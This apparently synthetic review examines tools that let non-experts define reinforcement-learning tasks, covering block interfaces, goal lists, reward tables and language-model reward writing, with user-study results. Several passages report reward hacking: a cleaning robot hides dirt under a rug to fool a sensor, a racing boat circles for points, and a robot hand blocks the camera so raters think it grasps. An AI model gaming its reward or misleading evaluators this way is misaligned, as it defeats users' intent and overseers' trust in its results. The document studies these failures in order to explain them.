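# Tools that let non-experts train reinforcement-learning agents, and the gap between what users intend and what agents learn

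## What a non-expert does when training an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward. Engineers have used it to play Go and video games, control robots and steer balloons through the atmosphere. People decide what the agent can sense, which actions it can take and what earns reward. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (Taylor, 2023) argues that people are part of the method throughout, from choosing a problem to deciding to put a trained agent to work.

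Specialists have mostly made the decisions involved in training an agent. Interactive tools hand some of these decisions to non-experts, meaning people without training in reinforcement learning. A non-expert may know the task very well, as a nurse knows how to prepare a ward or a householder knows where the cups go. But they usually lack a sense of how a learning algorithm will use a click, a rating or a sentence. Training can therefore run without a fault and end in a high score, and the agent may still behave in a way its user never wanted.

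### The learning loop

The simulated cleaning task in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) illustrates states, actions, rewards and episodes. A robot works on a floor of five by five cells, four of them dirty and one holding a disposal bin. The state consists of the robot's position, the condition of every cell, and whether the robot is carrying dirt. At each step the robot takes one of six actions: moving in one of four directions, vacuuming, or covering the dirt in its cell with a rug. Vacuuming on the bin's cell empties the load. The action changes the state, and a reward function assigns a number to what the robot has done or reached. After forty steps the episode ends and the floor returns to its starting condition.

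The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In the first episodes, the robot chooses at random. The learning algorithm estimates how much reward each action leads to, now and later, and revises the estimate after every step. As the estimates improve, the robot chooses the action with the highest estimate more often. It keeps trying other actions throughout training, because it cannot learn how good an action is without trying it. After 300 episodes, Osei's robot still acted at random on one step in twenty.

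Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour. Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts against one now:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here G is the return and r₂, for example, is the reward two steps ahead. Suppose a cleaning robot has only enough charge for one job. It can clean up a crumb two steps away, worth 1 point, or a spill twenty steps away, worth 3 points.

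With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a crumb with a reward of 1 that is 2 steps away has a discounted value of 0.95² × 1 = 0.90, and a spill with a reward of 3 that is 20 steps away has a higher value of 0.95²⁰ × 3 = 1.08. With γ = 0.90, the crumb has the higher value, at 0.90² × 1 = 0.81 compared with 0.90²⁰ × 3 = 0.36 for the spill.

The best policy sends the agent to the spill in one case and to the crumb in the other, even though the user gave the same points both times. The difference comes from a setting that a tool may never display.

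A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal description of a task, consists of states, actions, the effects of actions, rewards and a discount factor. The effects can be uncertain, so the MDP gives a probability for each state that could follow an action. A person defines a task for a reinforcement-learning agent by filling in these parts, or by using a tool that fills in some of them.

### Where a tool lets the user act

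The user can start by defining the task, before the robot moves. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study with 409 people, some participants did this by arranging on-screen blocks that represented a household robot's goals. During training, the user can watch the robot and press a button to rate its behaviour as good or bad, a signal researchers call human reward. The user can also judge recorded behaviour, often by picking the better of two short clips. Some tools accept demonstrations. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier result of Taylor's in simulated soccer, where three minutes of human guidance reduced learning time by seven hours.

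Users also have to watch progress through charts, replays or simulations, and correct the robot when it does something unwanted. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that there is less research on whether people can tell that their feedback improved the policy than on how agents learn from people. A user who cannot tell has no good way to decide what to correct or when to stop.

The tool's designer has to decide which part of the learning algorithm the user's on-screen input will change. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) reviews work from 2010 to 2019 in robotics, game AI and human-computer interaction, and sorts it by four such parts, or "design dimensions".

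| Part of the algorithm | What the user's input changes | In the cleaning task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The number the agent receives | A press of "good" adds a point |
| Policy | The choice of action itself | The user advises "go left", and the robot's rule for that state shifts towards it |
| Exploration process | Which actions the agent tries | The user points at the bin, and the robot tries actions that lead there |
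| Value function | The estimates of future reward | The tool combines estimates built from the user's demonstrations with the robot's own |

Two tools with identical buttons can respond differently to the same press. One adds the press to the agent's reward, while another treats "bad" as a reason to remove that action from the options in that state. The survey cites evidence that agents learn more efficiently from good-or-bad judgements when these are treated as information about the policy rather than as reward, but also evidence that users find this way of working unpleasant. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi found that guiding exploration makes the most efficient use of a person's effort. However, to reach a spot the user points at, a robot needs a model of how its actions change the world, and such models are hard to build for complicated settings. Results from small worlds also transfer poorly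 to more complex ones. Extra rewards from users worked well in grid worlds for every type of user, but even experts found them hard to use in a version of Super Mario.

### Three places where intent is lost

Between what a user wants and what an agent does, intent can go missing in three places:

- The user gives a signal that does not match what the user wants.
- The algorithm takes the signal to mean something the user did not mean.
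- The agent finds an unwanted way to score well.

The division follows *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). The paper sorts the failures of systems trained on people's judgements, chiefly chatbots, into problems with the human feedback, the reward model (a reward function that the system estimates from that feedback) and the policy. The same division also works for tools in which the user writes the reward directly.

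Even careful people can give a faulty signal, because they leave out what seems obvious and cannot judge what they cannot see. Specialists have the same trouble. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), practitioners often adjust a reward function by trial and error until the agent's behaviour looks acceptable. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) offers a precise test, based on the exact sequence of states and actions that the user has in mind. The objective is correct for that sequence if an agent that pursues the objective perfectly could produce it, and underspecified if such an agent could also produce some other sequence. A reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour equally good, so it is correct for whatever the user had in mind, but it is also underspecified and useless as an instruction.

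An algorithm can also learn the wrong thing from a sound signal. Suppose the user presses "good" as the robot empties its load into the bin, but the press arrives a second late, when the robot has already turned towards the sofa. The algorithm then credits the turn. Even with perfect timing, it would be unclear whether the praise was for the last movement or for the whole trip. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list several remedies, such as spreading each press over several past steps or pausing the agent so that the user can answer. All of these depend on a guess about how people respond, and small changes in the assumed timing had a large effect on performance in one experiment that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite. Rani and colleagues see this as a general problem with feedback that feels natural, because the user has less control over how the system interprets it than with an explicit goal or score.

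Either kind of error can leave the agent with a misspecified reward, meaning that the behaviour that scores best under the stated or learned reward is not the behaviour the user wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a reward is misspecified if it ranks any behaviours in a different order from the true objective. By that definition, a reward that ranks two bad ways of cleaning in the wrong order is misspecified, even if it ranks the best way first. For a householder who sees only the trained robot, the behaviour ranked first matters most.

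Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward while defeating its purpose. Osei, for example, rewarded the cleaning robot according to a cheap sensor that counted the cells that did not look dirty, including any where a rug hid the dirt. After 500 training episodes, the robot's policy reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24. It covered dirt twice and delivered none to the bin.

Osei also wrote two policies by hand and ran them on twenty floor layouts. The policy that hid the dirt scored 24.0 on average, almost the same as the 23.9 for the policy that carried it to the bin, even though the first delivered nothing and the second delivered 3.6 loads out of 4. Discounting helps explain why the robot learns to hide dirt under the rug. It can then go straight to the next dirty cell and collect that reward sooner than if it had to travel to the bin first. Osei created the gap on purpose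 and trained on a single layout, so the experiment shows how hacking arises but not how often it would happen in a household product.

Hacking also happens without anyone planning it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, including a well-known one from 2016 in which researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's own score as reward. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored about 20 percent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the reward from gaps in the training environment, such as a simulator bug that lets the agent skip the challenge. The difference matters to non-experts because they can often restate a goal but can seldom fix a simulator.

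An agent can still learn something the user didn't intend when a person provides the reward. In another account, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The raters honestly reported what they saw, but they couldn't judge depth from the single camera angle, and training amplified their mistake. The researchers solved this case by adding visual cues for depth.

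A bad result can also come from incomplete training. Osei later penalised the robot for hiding dirt or failing to deliver it, and added examples of proper cleaning. The robot stopped hiding dirt but still delivered only two of the four loads in its forty steps, because it had not finished learning an efficient route. To a user watching, a robot that has learned the wrong task can look much like one that has partly learned the right task, but the two problems need different corrections.

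### Removing the programming, or helping with intent

Some tools let users train an agent without writing code. *EasyRL* (Hulbert, Spillers and colleagues, 2020) is an early graphical example. The user picks an agent and an environment from menus, sets the training parameters, presses a button, and watches the environment alongside graphs of average reward and training loss. But the agents on the menu are algorithms with names like SARSA and DDQN, and the built-in tasks come with their rewards already written. Users with a task of their own must supply a custom environment in code. EasyRL makes experiments easier to run, but it doesn't help users specify what the experiments should achieve.

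*Q-Learning Lab* (2026) is teaching software that runs in a browser with nothing to install, so students can study how a simple agent learns in a grid world. That understanding may well help someone who later has to train an agent for a real purpose.

Other tools ask users for goals, plain descriptions, judgements or comparisons, and turn the answers into a reward or a policy. The two kinds of tool overlap. *MyoInteract* (2026), a tool for training simulated users of physical interfaces, lets people set up a task with sliders and immediately shows them the effect. Eight of the twelve participants in its study were novices in reinforcement learning, and participants generally found the set-up intuitive. Their comments are good evidence that the controls were clear, but a tool with clear controls can still produce an agent that doesn't do what the user had in mind.

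### Who the users are

"User" can mean very different people in this literature. Taylor separates laypeople from subject-matter experts, business staff, operations engineers and machine-learning specialists, and suggests asking each for input they are able to give. For example, a pilot can demonstrate flying, while a layperson can say which of two flights looked better. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi would also consider how a person prefers to teach and how much harm an error could do.

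Many studies of "users" recruit people who already know the method. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interface for comparing many behaviours at once. In seven of ten sessions, it led to better policies than the usual method of comparing two at a time. All ten participants had at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning and used it in their daily work, so the result is weak evidence about first-time users. Much research on learning from comparisons involves no people. According to *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, researchers rely mainly on programs that imitate human judgements because collecting real ones takes so much effort.

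Such substitutions are risky. Taylor and colleagues cite a study of robots learning from demonstrations in which non-roboticists behaved significantly differently from roboticists, and the difference changed how well some algorithms performed. Taylor's team built HIPPO Gym, an open-source platform, partly to make broader recruitment practical. It connects a website to a learning agent, so participants anywhere can demonstrate a task, give feedback, click on the agent's mistakes or change the speed. Researchers can connect it to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks.

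Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues (*SHARPIE*, 2025) considered HIPPO Gym too narrow because it handles one agent at a time and treats the human only as a teacher. Their web platform, SHARPIE, aims to support several people and several agents together. They list eight uses, including scoring an agent's moves in a maze, describing a task in text for an agent in Minecraft, and helping villagers and dam operators agree on how much water to release. They planned to implement only some of these at first. Both platforms are tools for researchers, who still have to choose the participants.

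## Stating a task with blocks, goals and scores

Before an agent can learn a task, someone has to supply the parts of the MDP. Specialists do this in code, listing the states and actions and assigning a number to each outcome. Ayalew and colleagues built two drag-and-drop interfaces for people who don't program robots to do the same. Rani and colleagues studied only the objective, comparing a list of facts that should be true at the end with a table of scores. Both studies measured whether people could state a task in a form that software could use. Participants often could not, and many made the same kind of mistake.

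### From blocks to a policy

The tool that Ayalew and colleagues built shows a simulated home with a kitchen, a bedroom, a playroom and a porch, where a robot moves between rooms and carries toys, coffee and mail. In the simpler version, goal-only programming, the user states only what should be true when the job is done. To get a toy from the kitchen to the playroom, the user drags an "and" block into a goal slot and fills its two gaps with "I am in the playroom" and "a toy is in the room". The "I" is the robot, which perceives only the room it is in and doesn't remember the others, so it can recognise that a job is finished only when it is somewhere it can see the result.

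Each goal goes into a slot for high, medium or low priority. Ayalew and colleagues chose these labels because even experts struggle to pick good reward numbers, and they worried that numbers would overwhelm everyone else. The software then turns the user's entry into a policy:

1. It lists every state the home can be in, including where the robot, the person and each object are.
2. It adds every action the robot can take, such as going to a room, picking something up or putting it down.
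3. It finds the states in which the user's goal is true and gives them a reward of 5 for high priority, 3 for medium or 1 for low.
4. It calculates a policy. In the published timings, the discount factor was 0.92.
5. It plays simulations of the robot following the policy from random starting points.

The calculation in step 4 is a standard method, value iteration. Every state starts with a value of zero. The software then goes through all the states repeatedly and updates each one:

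V(s) = R(s) + γ × (the highest V that one action can lead to)

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s. After the first pass, only the goal states have a value. The second pass gives a value to the states one action away from a goal, and each later pass adds the states one action further out. The robot can then reach a goal from any room by always choosing the action that leads to the state with the highest value.

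The software already knows what each action does in the simulated home, so it needs no trial and error. The median calculation took 0.047 seconds on a laptop. This makes the tool a fairly clean test of how well people state tasks, because unfinished training can't be the reason the robot does the wrong thing.

In the full version, the user also has to list the states and actions. For the toy, the user lists four actions (go to the kitchen, go to the playroom, pick up the toy, put it down) and four conditions for the robot to check, such as whether its hands are empty. If the user forgets one, the robot may have no way to do the job. A shorter list gives the software less to calculate, but this hardly matters in a home with four rooms; the median time fell to 0.008 seconds.

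### What 409 people made with the blocks

Ayalew and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a website for paid research studies. About a third had some programming experience, and 7.6% had some experience with reinforcement learning. Each person learned one of four methods from a tutorial and used it on three of ten household tasks. Two methods were the goal-only and full versions, and the other two were ordinary ways of programming. In sequential programming, the user lists actions in order and can add loops and conditions. In trigger-action programming, the user writes if-then rules.

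A program counted as correct only if the robot reached the expected result in every simulated run. Tasks with random elements had five runs.

| Method | Correct programs | Average number of blocks | Usability score (0–100) | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 72% | 6.2 | 67.9 | 4.12 |
| Trigger-action | 68% | 10.2 | 68.9 | 4.31 |
| Goal-only | 60% | 2.8 | 61.6 | 4.05 |
| Full | 51% | 8.7 | 54.5 | 3.63 |

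The full version did significantly worse on correctness than every other method. Ayalew and colleagues call the goal-only version a "viable alternative" to ordinary programming, but the evidence is mixed. Its users scored significantly lower on correctness than those who programmed step by step, by 12 percentage points. The 8-point gap between goal-only and trigger-action programming could be due to chance, as could the differences in usability. Goal-only programs were by far the shortest, but people took about four to five minutes per task with every method.

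Ayalew and colleagues also argue that goal-only programming copes better with uncertainty. They say in their discussion that it beat both ordinary methods on tasks with many possibilities, such as fetching a toy that could be in any room. But in their own test for this feature, it significantly beat only trigger-action programming. The study's *Supplementary Material* (2025), which compares the methods task by task, lists no significant win for goal-only programming, even on the random-toy task. It lists two tasks on which goal-only users did significantly worse than both ordinary groups: clearing three pieces of mail off the porch, and taking coffee or mail, whichever was on the porch, to the kitchen.

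Those two tasks also weaken the argument about uncertainty. The study measured the effect of a feature by comparing a task that had it with one that did not. The argument rests on three such comparisons, for an unknown starting situation, an unknown end point and a large number of possibilities. In all three, the task without the feature was one of the two on which goal-only users had done badly. Their performance therefore had less room to drop on the task with the feature, which may explain part of their apparent robustness.

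On the other eight tasks, the supplement reports no significant difference between goal-only programming and either ordinary method. But each task had only about thirty people per method, and a test of that size can easily miss a real difference. The study does support the claim that most first-time users could state a household task as a goal after a short tutorial, though less reliably than they could write out the steps.

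Goal-only users got four in ten of their programs wrong, yet they rated their confidence at 4.05 out of 5, almost the same as people who programmed in steps. The averages don't show whether the people with wrong programs were the confident ones. Still, many people probably submitted a program that failed and believed it worked, even though they could run simulations first. The tool had nothing to help users find faults, and Ayalew and colleagues name this lack as an obstacle.

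They also sorted the mistakes. Among the 50 goal-only users who submitted a wrong program:

- 23 overlooked a situation the robot could meet, for example by dealing with the coffee but not the mail.
- 17 entered each step of the job as a goal, instead of the final result.
- 15 gave no clear order of priority where the task needed one.
- 10 misunderstood what the robot would have to sense.
- 6 misused the "and" block.

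It is surprising that 46% of these users had missed a case, because one attraction of stating a goal is that the user no longer has to think of every case. The share was about the same among people who went wrong with the ordinary methods (48% for sequential and 45% for trigger-action programming). In the full version, the most common mistake was leaving out states or actions that the robot needed, which its design makes easy to do. Of the 53 people with wrong programs, 26 made this mistake.

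The porch task shows why sensing caused trouble. A person would probably think the job is finished when the last letter is indoors. But the robot can confirm that the porch is clear only by standing on it and seeing no mail, so the correct goal sends it back outside. To write that goal, the user has to know how the robot perceives the home, in addition to what should happen to the mail.

### Goals against scores

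Ayalew's tool hides the reward numbers because its designers expected people to struggle with them. Rani and colleagues tested that expectation by showing 15 people videos of an agent doing a job and asking them to write an objective that would produce the same behaviour. The three settings were a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and keep its battery charged. Each person wrote the objective for each setting twice, once as a list of goals and once as a table of rewards, which gave 45 of each.

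Participants stated a goal by listing the facts that should be true at the end. They stated a reward by putting scores in any cells they liked in a grid that paired facts with actions. A score of 50 in the cell for "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "exit the task" would give the robot 50 points for ending the task with the suitcase in its hand. The grids had only six or seven facts and four or five actions.

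Rani and colleagues first worked out what each form can express. In their scheme, an objective is underspecified if other behaviour could satisfy it equally well. It is overspecified if it allows only the intended behaviour but a smaller objective would have done the same. The size of a goal is the number of facts in it, and the size of a reward is the number of nonzero scores. Too much detail can stop an agent from finding a better method, while too little can allow behaviour nobody wanted.

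They show that scores can express some things that goals cannot. If the user wants the robot to take a detour, a goal describes only the end, and the shortest plan to that end skips the detour. Some reward function always fits the detour, but their proof relies on a reward of zero for everything, which fits every other path equally well, so it doesn't establish that scores can single the detour out.

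They also show how to turn any goal into a reward by giving the agent 1 point for each goal fact that is true when it exits. This works only if later rewards aren't discounted too heavily. With two goal facts and a discount factor γ of 0.92, an agent that has achieved one of them does better to exit at once if the second would take nine more steps, because 2 × 0.92⁹ ≈ 0.94, which is less than 1.

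Rani and colleagues expected people to do better with goals. The main study found the opposite, and two follow-ups then removed the difference:

| Version of the study | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, three settings | 15 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Videos also mark facts that stop being true | 5 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Suitcase setting only, scores for facts without actions | 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

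Most of the wrong goal lists contained a fact that was true only in the middle of the job. In the suitcase video, the robot picks up the case, carries it and puts it down. People listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as a goal, although the robot's hand was empty at the end. Everything on a goal list must be true at once, so no plan could satisfy their lists. Including the same fact in the score grid often did no harm, because the robot could collect a few points for picking up the case and still earn the most by finishing the job.

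The marking rules also slightly favoured rewards. The researchers compared each goal list with the right answer, but judged each reward table by the behaviour it produced. Four of the 21 reward tables marked correct were underspecified, so the agent could also have behaved differently. Excluding those four still leaves 17 correct reward tables to 8 correct goal lists.

In the first follow-up, new videos showed which facts became false as the robot worked. The share of correct goal lists rose to 73%, so people could write them once they noticed what was no longer true. In the second, participants scored only facts, not actions. Rani and colleagues conclude from the tie that the actions in the original grid had helped people write rewards. That is hard to reconcile with their own figures, because the share of correct rewards rose from 47% to 67% when the actions were removed. The follow-up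 also used only one of the three settings, which could explain the change equally well.

Another 15 people did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos a goal or a reward table would produce. They were right 42 out of 45 times for goals and 41 out of 45 for rewards. Reading an objective of this size seems much easier than writing one.

Participants wrote goals faster than rewards, averaging 82 seconds for a goal list and 149 for a reward table. They also found goals less mentally demanding, rating them 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 12.7 for rewards. Thirteen of the 15 participants found goals easier, and 11 found them more intuitive. But they got fewer than one in five goal lists right, so a tool designer who relied only on their comments would have chosen the form that failed more often.

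These findings come from very few people. The 45 answers in the main study came from 15 participants, and the paper's statistical tests on time and workload treat the answers as if they were independent. In the first follow-up, goals led by a single answer. A third of the main group had taken an AI course, and three of the 15 called their knowledge of AI advanced or expert. The tasks had no randomness and involved only a few facts. Rani and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary. They cast doubt on the common assumption that non-experts can't write rewards, but are too limited to show that rewards and goals are equally good.

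### Steps in place of an end state

In both studies, people described how to do the job when the software needed a description of the finished job. This mistake was made by the 17 goal-only users who listed every step, 20 users of the full version, and most of those who wrote wrong goal lists in Rani and colleagues' study. It is a natural way to explain a task to another person, who understands that "pick up the coffee" is a step toward a further goal.

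If the software uses a single goal list, an extra step can make the goal impossible. If it gives each goal its own reward, the robot is rewarded for the extra step itself and may never get past it.

The following example is constructed to show how. A user wants a robot to bring coffee and enters two goals, "holding the coffee" at medium priority and "coffee delivered" at high priority. As in Ayalew's tool, these become rewards of 3 and 5, and γ is 0.92. The robot has the coffee in its hand and could complete the delivery in four steps. If it simply keeps holding the cup, it earns 3 at every step:

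3 + 3 × 0.92 + 3 × 0.92² + … = 3 / (1 − 0.92) = 37.5

Now suppose that delivery pays once and ends the task. The robot earns 3 on each of the four steps and then collects its 5, discounted by four steps:

3 × (1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³) + 0.92⁴ × 5 = 10.6 + 3.6 = 14.2

Holding the coffee forever is worth more than twice as much as delivering it, so the best policy is never to deliver it. The user can't fix this by changing the priority labels, because even with "holding the coffee" at low priority, holding is worth 12.5 and delivering is worth 7.1.

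Suppose instead that the task never ends, and that the robot earns 5 at every step for as long as the coffee stays delivered:

10.6 + 0.92⁴ × 5 / (1 − 0.92) = 10.6 + 44.8 = 55.4

Now delivery wins easily, even though the user has entered the same two goals. The outcome depends on a convention in the code that the screen doesn't show.

Both conventions are in normal use. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a plain sum of rewards as suitable for tasks that are certain to end, and discounting as suitable for those that may go on forever. Designers often discount in both cases, so the discount factor does not show which kind of task the software has set up. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) notes that many learning algorithms must assume a value for what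 comes after the end. The usual assumption is zero, which can cause problems even for specialists. In simulations, it made learning significantly worse under some reward designs.

The tutorial in Ayalew's study told participants that the robot would reach its goals "as quickly and as often as possible", which suggests that the robot scores each time it reaches a goal. Repeated scoring would fix the coffee example but create other problems. If the user gives both goals high priority, holding the coffee and delivering it are each worth 62.5, so the scores don't favor delivery.

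The labels can also mislead. According to the tutorial, a robot with a high-priority and a medium-priority goal would choose the high one if it could not do both. Rewards of 5 and 3 don't guarantee this, because the software weighs the size of a reward against the delay in reaching it. For example, a robot that is already meeting a medium-priority goal will stay there if it would have to abandon that goal and travel seven steps without reward to reach a high-priority one. Staying is worth 37.5 and leaving is worth 0.92⁷ × 62.5 = 34.9. If the high-priority goal were six steps away, the robot would leave.

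Specialists would often write the coffee task the other way round, with a penalty for every step until the job is done. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby and Zhou, 2022) found that an agent learns faster from such a penalty than from a reward at the goal, and that giving a reward in every state helps only if it is carefully designed. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and the task ends at delivery, the robot's total penalty is 12.5 for holding the coffee forever and 3.5 for delivering it, so it delivers. Users of Ayalew's tool could not have entered a penalty, because all three priority levels are positive.

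### Tools that accept steps

If people naturally list steps, a tool can be built around that habit. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) describes Polaris, a tablet tool in which the user draws a chain of checkpoints, each holding facts that should be true at that point in the job. In the paper's example, a caregiver wants a robot to serve lunch to a resident who has to be in their own room to eat. The caregiver draws one checkpoint for telling the resident that lunch is coming and a second for having the full tray on the table. An early checkpoint such as "holding the coffee" would do no harm, because the robot moves on as soon as it is true.

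Polaris has no reward function, so users don't have to decide how much lingering is worth. A planner, which is a program that uses a description of what each action requires and changes, fills in the actions between the checkpoints. Users can still set contradictory checkpoints, such as a one-armed robot holding two things at once, and Polaris then leaves the checkpoint and everything that depends on it out of the plan. The tool shows the plan before the robot moves, and in a study with 32 people this display helped users write better programs.

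*Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) lets people write down every step of a task and then helps them shorten the list. It first removes the steps that a later one implies. For instance, a robot can't deliver ibuprofen to a doctor without picking it up and finding the doctor, so only the delivery needs to stay. The user can put any step back. The user then says whether each remaining step matters as an action or only for its outcome, and finally which steps can happen in any order. This turns a procedure into something close to the end state that a goal-based tool needs.

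Sixty-one people tried the software online. About half worked on a set task in a simulated hospital, and the software cut their lists from 9.5 steps to 4.5 on average. The rest chose their own task, and their lists fell from 5.9 steps to 3.1. Few people put steps back, which Li and Porfirio take as a sign that participants agreed with the cuts. The robot's plans shortened only a little, from 22.3 actions to 20.0 in the set task.

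Correctness could also be checked on the set task, because the researchers had told participants that the patient must end up with ibuprofen and a doctor with an X-ray file. After the automatic cuts, 21 of 28 lists achieved both goals. The later stages, in which people reviewed the list and chose between actions and outcomes, didn't change that number. Cutting steps can remove detail the user didn't mean but can't add a goal the user forgot. The tasks people chose themselves had no right answer to check against, so the shorter lists may or may not have been closer to what they wanted.

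*Supporting End Users in Defining Reinforcement-Learning Problems for Human-Robot Interactions*, by Zhao, Littman and colleagues, proposes a tool to help users catch parts they forgot to specify. It would review a user's MDP and recommend changes before training starts. The user would pick states, actions and rewarded outcomes from menus. Those who find this difficult could write if-then statements about what the robot should do, such as "IF a person starts hitting the robot THEN the robot should run away". From that statement, the software would infer that the robot needs to detect whether someone is hitting it and be able to run away.

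The software would then suggest adding what seems relevant and removing what seems redundant, and the user would accept or reject each suggestion. In one example, the user wants a shop robot to keep customers satisfied, as measured by an exit survey. The tool recommends that the robot take account of customers' ages, since children might be more likely to get in its way, and adds running away as a possible action. After training, the user sees that the robot walks off whenever someone blocks its path. The user wonders whether a polite request would work better, adds that action and trains the robot again.

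This would address the most common fault in Ayalew's full version, missing states and actions. Goal-only programming avoids that fault by including every state and action, but this takes more computation when the robot can do more than move things between four rooms. The if-then option also suits people who think in steps. But a rule about when to run away doesn't specify the purpose of running away or how much it matters compared with a satisfied customer, so someone still has to choose the reward. Users also have to judge each recommendation from their own understanding of the task, and someone who didn't think of a feature may not know whether the robot needs it. Zhao and colleagues planned a user study, possibly with a comparison group working without the recommendations, but their proposal reports no results.

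## Describing a task in words

Block tools and goal lists give users a fixed vocabulary, and many people who used them left out something the software needed. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can also write code, lets the user type a sentence instead. The language model fills in the states, actions and scores so that the user doesn't have to think of every one, but it may fill them in differently than the user would have.

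### From a sentence to a policy

Suppose a householder tells a home robot to "tidy up without disturbing anyone". The example and its numbers are constructed, but most tools of this kind would follow the same steps:

1. The tool sends the language model a prompt containing the sentence and a description of what the robot can sense and do, often as program code.
2. The model writes reward code, a short program that calculates the reward at each step. It might give 5 points for each object put away and take off 2 points for each step the robot spends within two metres of a person.
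3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on that reward.
4. The user watches a video of the trained robot, or the software measures how well it did.
5. The user describes what went wrong, the model rewrites the code, and training starts again.

The user never mentioned a 5-point reward for picking up a toy, a 2-point penalty for each step near a sleeping person, or a two-metre cutoff for "near", but these numbers determine whether the robot picks up a toy lying beside someone asleep. Ignoring discounting, if the robot has to spend two steps near the sleeper, it gains 5 − 4 = 1 point and picks up the toy. If it needs three steps, it would lose a point (5 − 6 = −1), so it leaves the toy.

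### Eureka and Text2Reward

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this approach, gave a language model a user's description of good behaviour or a few examples of it. The model then judged the agent directly during training, without any reward code. Later in 2023, Text2Reward and Eureka had the model write the reward code instead, and a lot of subsequent work builds on these two systems.

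In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an expert first describes the robot and its surroundings in code. The user then types an instruction, and GPT-4 writes the reward. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards worked about as well as rewards tuned by experts, or better. The paper also showed how a user could clear up an ambiguity. When told to make a simulated four-legged robot lie down, the system trained a policy that left the body the wrong way up. The user typed that the torso "should be top down, not bottom up", and the next policy left it that way up. The researchers played the user, looking only at a video of the robot and a learning curve.

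Eureka automates the revision of reward functions. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions and the software trains a policy on each. The software then picks the best and gives GPT-4 a written summary of how each part of that reward changed during training, which GPT-4 uses to write the next 16 versions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) report in *Eureka* that these rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. That figure appears to include ties, since their detailed results show Eureka doing at least as well as the experts on 24 tasks (83%).

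Eureka needs a fitness function, a separate measure of success, to pick the best reward. The test tasks came with one, such as whether the robot hand had completed its task. Someone who wants a tidy home has no such measure, and writing one would be much like writing a reward. Ma and colleagues recognised this and tried replacing the automatic summary with a person's written comments on how a humanoid robot ran. They then showed 20 people unfamiliar with the work a video of the resulting robot beside a video of one trained with ordinary Eureka. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower.

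Researchers have since tried to remove the need for a fitness function. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, had language models derive the measures of success from the task description. Their system matched or beat Eureka, but its average reward candidate failed, so it had to run several times to find a good one. A model that misreads the description may also write a reward and a test that share the mistake, and the wrong behaviour would then pass the test.

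Other systems use more kinds of feedback. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) combined generated rewards with feedback from humans and from a model that can interpret images. Given text instructions, their system produced racing agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes specific ways generated rewards become misspecified and uses measurements from training to flag these problems during revision.

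### Which job to do, and how to do it

A request to tidy up quietly can contain a wish about order, such as finishing the bedroom before starting the kitchen, and a wish about manner, such as keeping away from people while carrying things. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, have a language model write a separate reward for each:

- r_H(o⁻, s, o) is the reward for choosing subtask o in state s, when the previous subtask was o⁻.
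- r_L(s, o, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s while working on subtask o.

A "flat" reward, r(s, a), depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a user wants a robot to alternate between carrying apples and eggs to a sink. Once one of each is in the sink, the state can be the same whichever came last. A flat reward must then give the same score for fetching an apple next in both cases, although the user wants this only if an egg came last. Qian and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that flat rewards cannot express some wishes. The proof takes the state as given, however, and a designer could remove this obstacle by adding "last item delivered" to the state.

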